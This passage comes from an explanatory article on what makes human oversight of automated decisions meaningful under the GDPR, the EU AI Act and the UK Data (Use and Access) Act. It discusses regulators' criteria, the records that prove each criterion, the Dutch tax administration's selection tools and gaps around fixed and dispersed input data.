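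### More than a token gesture

Under joint guidelines that European data protection authorities last revised in February 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human contributes to it. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

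In the guidelines' example, decisions are still solely automated when an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. If the employee treats the output as a recommendation and considers other factors, the decisions are no longer solely automated.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether officials have reviewed the cases, because an official who reads every file and agrees with a good system produces the same results as one who approves everything unread. None of the guidance discussed here sets a minimum override rate, and a fixed minimum would make little sense, since the best operator in the Israeli cheese factory would never have overridden an alert. But an agency whose officials never depart from the system's output needs other evidence that they examined the cases.

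The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, sets a higher standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. The team that caught 24 wrong recommendations but rejected 36 correct ones made the decisions worse, so it would not meet this definition, though it might pass the 2018 test because its members clearly influenced the results.

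The EDPS also proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system acts alone and arrange oversight accordingly. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so this presumption is advice on good practice and does not change the burden of proof in court. It is still a sensible starting point for an assessor, because the organisation holds the records that could disprove it.

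### The regulators' criteria

In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends assessing human involvement by examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

A prison officer who handles a report containing a prediction of reoffending has no authority to change the prediction or the judge's decision on parole. An advisory body can also lack authority. The EDPS describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

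Competence depends on the decision. Only a health professional in the right specialty can dispute an automated diagnosis with knowledge of the facts.

The AEPD uses "capacity" to mean that the person has the information, tools and time to act, and can act before the decision takes effect. Someone who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages each in an eight-hour day must read about 21 pages a minute. If software wrongly keeps a passenger off a flight, a reviewer who looks at the case the next morning is too late to prevent it.

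Diligence and independence concern what happens to people who disagree with the system. An organisation that has invested heavily in software may discourage staff from questioning it, or limit the number of results they can dispute. Pressure can also come from outside the organisation. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells both its reviewers and the algorithm's designers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

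The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025, organised under people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance covers screens that prevent automation bias, manageable workloads and real authority to override. Under the guidance, organisations should also monitor their reviewers, using measures such as override rates. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), confirms that meaningful intervention takes a decision outside Article 22. The guidance does not settle what counts as a decision or when its effect is significant, so an assessor has to answer both questions first.

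### Which records prove each criterion

An organisation subject to the GDPR must be able to show that it complies, so missing records count against it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) names many of the records that could serve as proof. The EDPS offers it for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance. The table matches the criteria with records from the checklist and adds a few that the AEPD's criteria imply, such as timestamps and staff targets.

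| Criterion | What the assessor has to establish | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The official can change the result | A task description that includes overriding, and a log of overrides that took effect |
| Competence | The official understands the decision and the system's limits | A list of the skills the post requires, training records that cover known failures, and results on cases decided without the system |
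| Information | The official can see the reasons for the output and facts the system did not use | Saved copies of the screen, and a log of the files the official opened |
| Timing | The official can act before the person feels the effect | The times of the output, the review and the first effect |
| Time per case | The workload allows a real review | The maximum number of cases per shift, and the number each official actually handled |
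| Independence | Disagreement brings no penalty | Written protection against reprisals, staff targets, and a record of how managers resolved disagreements |
| Diligence | The official examines the output | Results from planted errors, and a checked sample of favourable and unfavourable decisions |
| Governance | The organisation learns from failures | An analysis of each failure, and a new review of the oversight arrangements after each software update |

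Some of these records show what the organisation intended, and others show what its staff did. A task description would have shown that Polish clerks could change a profile, but only the log of their decisions would have shown that they hardly ever did. Similarly, if an agency's rules allow each official 40 cases a day, that leaves about 11 minutes per case in a working day of seven and a half hours. If the log shows 120 cases per official, they had under four minutes for each.

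The EDPS recommends checking a fixed share of the logs, for example 10 per cent. It also advises organisations to have more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, and to record how often these reviewers agree.

Frequent overrides are good evidence of human involvement, but they may also indicate that the software is unreliable. In the EDPS's view, an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. If an agency's officials reject 40 per cent of a tool's fraud flags, the agency might therefore be able to show that its decisions are not solely automated, but it would also have a reason to withdraw the tool.

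### How the Dutch tax administration fared

The Dutch tax administration uses selection tools to pick out tax returns and other cases for closer attention. In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority advised on when this is lawful without a specific law. Significant effects may follow only after meaningful human intervention, and selection itself must not automatically have other significant effects. The tax administration must also continually check for and prevent discrimination, and make the selection sufficiently known to the people affected.

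In March 2025 the authority asked for details of the tools in use, and its *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) reports the answers. There were more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The tax administration reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent. It did not know whether the others involved human intervention.

It had carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for fewer than 10 per cent of the tools. A DPIA is a written analysis of the risks to people, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Under the 2018 guidelines, it should record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria were based on general experience or nobody had recorded their source. The authority commented that anything unrecorded cannot count as demonstrable.

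The authority told the tax administration to find out whether the reported human intervention was meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. It did not itself find that the intervention was meaningless. The tax administration replied that it had further documents, some unfinished and some not yet in use, which the authority could not take into account. The figures therefore reflect missing proof of meaningful intervention and do not establish that the reviewing was bad. They also show that a "yes" in the box for human intervention is weak evidence that the intervention was meaningful.

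Inspectors may have handled many of the selected taxpayers' cases carefully, but if the tax administration cannot show this, a taxpayer who challenges the decision has a strong argument that it was automated.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 22 applies to simple rules and machine learning alike, whereas the AI Act applies only to AI systems. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that public bodies use to grant or reclaim benefits, employers use to select staff, and police use to assess people. A hand-written averaging rule like Robodebt's would probably fall outside the Act, although Article 22 could still apply to its results.

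Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context.

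The people who oversee the system must be able to:

1. understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions;
2. remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act's awareness requirement is modest. A provider could meet it partly with an on-screen warning or a section in the manual, but in the experiments Green reviewed, automation bias persisted after training. The Act rightly identifies automation bias as a danger but does not require anyone to measure whether overseers avoid it. Planting errors and recording whether overseers catch them would measure this.

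Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

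A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the system's log must identify them. Legislators can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate there. Such exemptions lift the requirement for some of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

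The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. Of 1,000 false matches, one reviewer would confirm 200, while two who judged independently would both confirm only 40. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, the number would stay at 200. An assessor should therefore check whether the screen hides the first answer until the second reviewer has decided.

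A system can comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22. An agency could give one trained official a stop button for software that suspends thousands of payments a day. That might be adequate oversight of the system, but most of the individual decisions would still be solely automated because the official takes no part in them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

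The Digital Omnibus is the name of two separate legislative projects, one on the AI Act and one that includes the GDPR. Only the first had become law by the summer of 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but left their text unchanged. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some products, the European Commission may also limit the requirements where product law gives at least equal protection.

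Systems already in use have longer to comply. A benefits agency that introduced its scoring model in 2026 has until 2 August 2030, unless a significant change to the design brings the duties forward. A private employer whose hiring software was on the market before December 2027 has no final deadline and must comply only if the design changes significantly. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but it also makes it lawful to use many high-risk systems for years without the Act's oversight measures.

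The regulation also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

None of this changed Article 22, because the regulation leaves the GDPR unaffected. Separately, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 on 19 November 2025. Under that proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the existing prohibition with its limited exceptions. The change would help lenders and other companies that want to automate routine contracts, but it would remove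 one argument for involving a person.

Member states seemed reluctant to change Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text dropped the change. In spring 2026, the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* still described the Omnibus as a proposal. Article 22 keeps its present wording unless Parliament and the member states agree to change it.

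### The UK's new rules

The UK made a larger change with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act puts the regulators' test into statute, so a decision counts as solely automated unless a person is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The government can also make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

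Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make most solely automated decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, so an agency that decides disability benefits from medical records has much less freedom than one that decides parking permits.

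*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, sets parallel rules for the police that use the same test but cover only adverse effects. The rules could therefore exclude a person who receives less protection because software rated the danger to them as low, unless a court treats the reduced protection as an adverse effect.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A hiring manager who sees only the candidates the software has not rejected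 would not meet this requirement. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### Fixed inputs and dispersed data

Most of these rules cover who the operator is, what they may do and how much time they have. They are less thorough about what comes between the operator and the outcome.

| Rule or guidance | Technical autonomy | Fixed inputs | Dispersed data sources |
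|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines | Indirectly, through the reviewer's competence | The reviewer should consider all relevant data | Nothing specific |
| AEPD's criteria | The reviewer should know the system's capabilities and limits | The reviewer should know which data the system left out | The reviewer should know how the organisation collected the inputs |
| EDPS's checklist | Plain-language reasons, confidence scores, a new review after updates | Nothing specific | Tracing a decision to its grounds, but not to whoever recorded the data |
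| AI Act | Oversight must match the level of autonomy | Deployers must ensure that inputs under their control are relevant | Providers must document the origin of training data |
| UK Act | Indirectly, through the extent of profiling | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The Dutch draft gives more attention to fixed inputs than the legislation does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether reviewers can disregard, complement or correct the data in the algorithm. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a reviewer can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is confidential for their protection.

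The draft also notes that asking for more information can harm the person and that privacy law limits what a reviewer may collect. The EDPS similarly recommends hiding sensitive data that reviewers do not strictly need. In the confidential address case, the screen could mark the address as protected without showing it or the reason.

Under these criteria, the benefits official who knows about a claimant's hospital stay can make a meaningful decision by taking it into account and overriding the score. An official allowed to use only the form's ten answers cannot consider all the relevant data, and the Dutch authority warns that such a decision might count as solely automated.

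Dispersed data is a harder case. Suppose another official has authority, training, an hour for each file and no pressure to agree. The file contains a missed appointment that a job centre clerk recorded by mistake. The official reads everything, finds nothing suspicious and stops the payment. This involvement is meaningful by almost any legal test, but the decision is still wrong. The AEPD comes closest to addressing this problem because it expects the reviewer to know how the organisation collected its data, but knowing the general procedure would not reveal one clerk's mistake.

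The AI Act has a similar gap. Its rules on the origin of data cover the datasets developers use to train, validate and test a model, so they don't apply to the missed appointment, which entered the file years later. A deployer must check inputs only to the extent that it controls them. An agency could argue that it does not control what a job centre records, which would make the duty weakest where the sources are most dispersed.

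Other parts of the GDPR fill some of the gap. They require personal data to be accurate, and they let claimants ask where the agency got their data and have wrong entries corrected. An organisation that corrects an entry must normally notify everyone it disclosed the entry to. But a claimant has to suspect a mistake before using these rights. Provenance records and data owners would help an official find the mistake first, but although they are good practice, none of the oversight rules in the table expressly requires them.

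### Can oversight become an empty procedure?

In *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion* (2020), the legal scholar Riikka Koulu criticised the EU's reliance on human oversight, warning that it can become an empty procedure. A rule may require a person to take part without specifying what that person should achieve, so an organisation can complete every step without changing its decisions.

The same criticism applies to the record-keeping in the regulators' guidance. An agency could write the task description, hold the training and sample 10 per cent of its logs, yet never act on what it finds. The EDPS's definitions partly answer this criticism because their test for oversight is its effect on decisions, but they are not binding.

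Lazcoz and de Hert (2023), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, defend human intervention only as part of wider governance. A reviewer at the end of the process cannot make up for an organisation that has given up responsibility for its system. The organisation has to use tools such as impact assessments to examine the system and decide what the reviewer is for. Lazcoz and de Hert also acknowledge that "meaningful" is difficult to define and that court decisions offer little help.

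This reply is persuasive about problems that a reviewer cannot fix. An official cannot add a field to a form or make a job centre keep better records, but the people who prepare a DPIA can require both before the system starts. Green similarly demands that agencies justify an algorithm, and their planned oversight of it, in advance. The Dutch tax administration's answers show the problem with skipping such assessments, since it reported human intervention for most of its tools but had assessed few of them.

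A DPIA can also become an empty procedure, for example if it states that "an official reviews every case" without examining whether this is true. The Digital Omnibus now lets deployers reuse parts of their DPIA in the separate fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires of public bodies and some companies. This avoids duplicate work, but deployers could also copy an untested claim from one document into the other.

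The benefits agency could include results and consequences in its assessment, so that it would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The assessment would list the facts that the form leaves out, name an owner for each data source and report how many planted errors officials caught. It would also state how many they must catch for the agency to keep using the software, and who must switch it off if they catch fewer.
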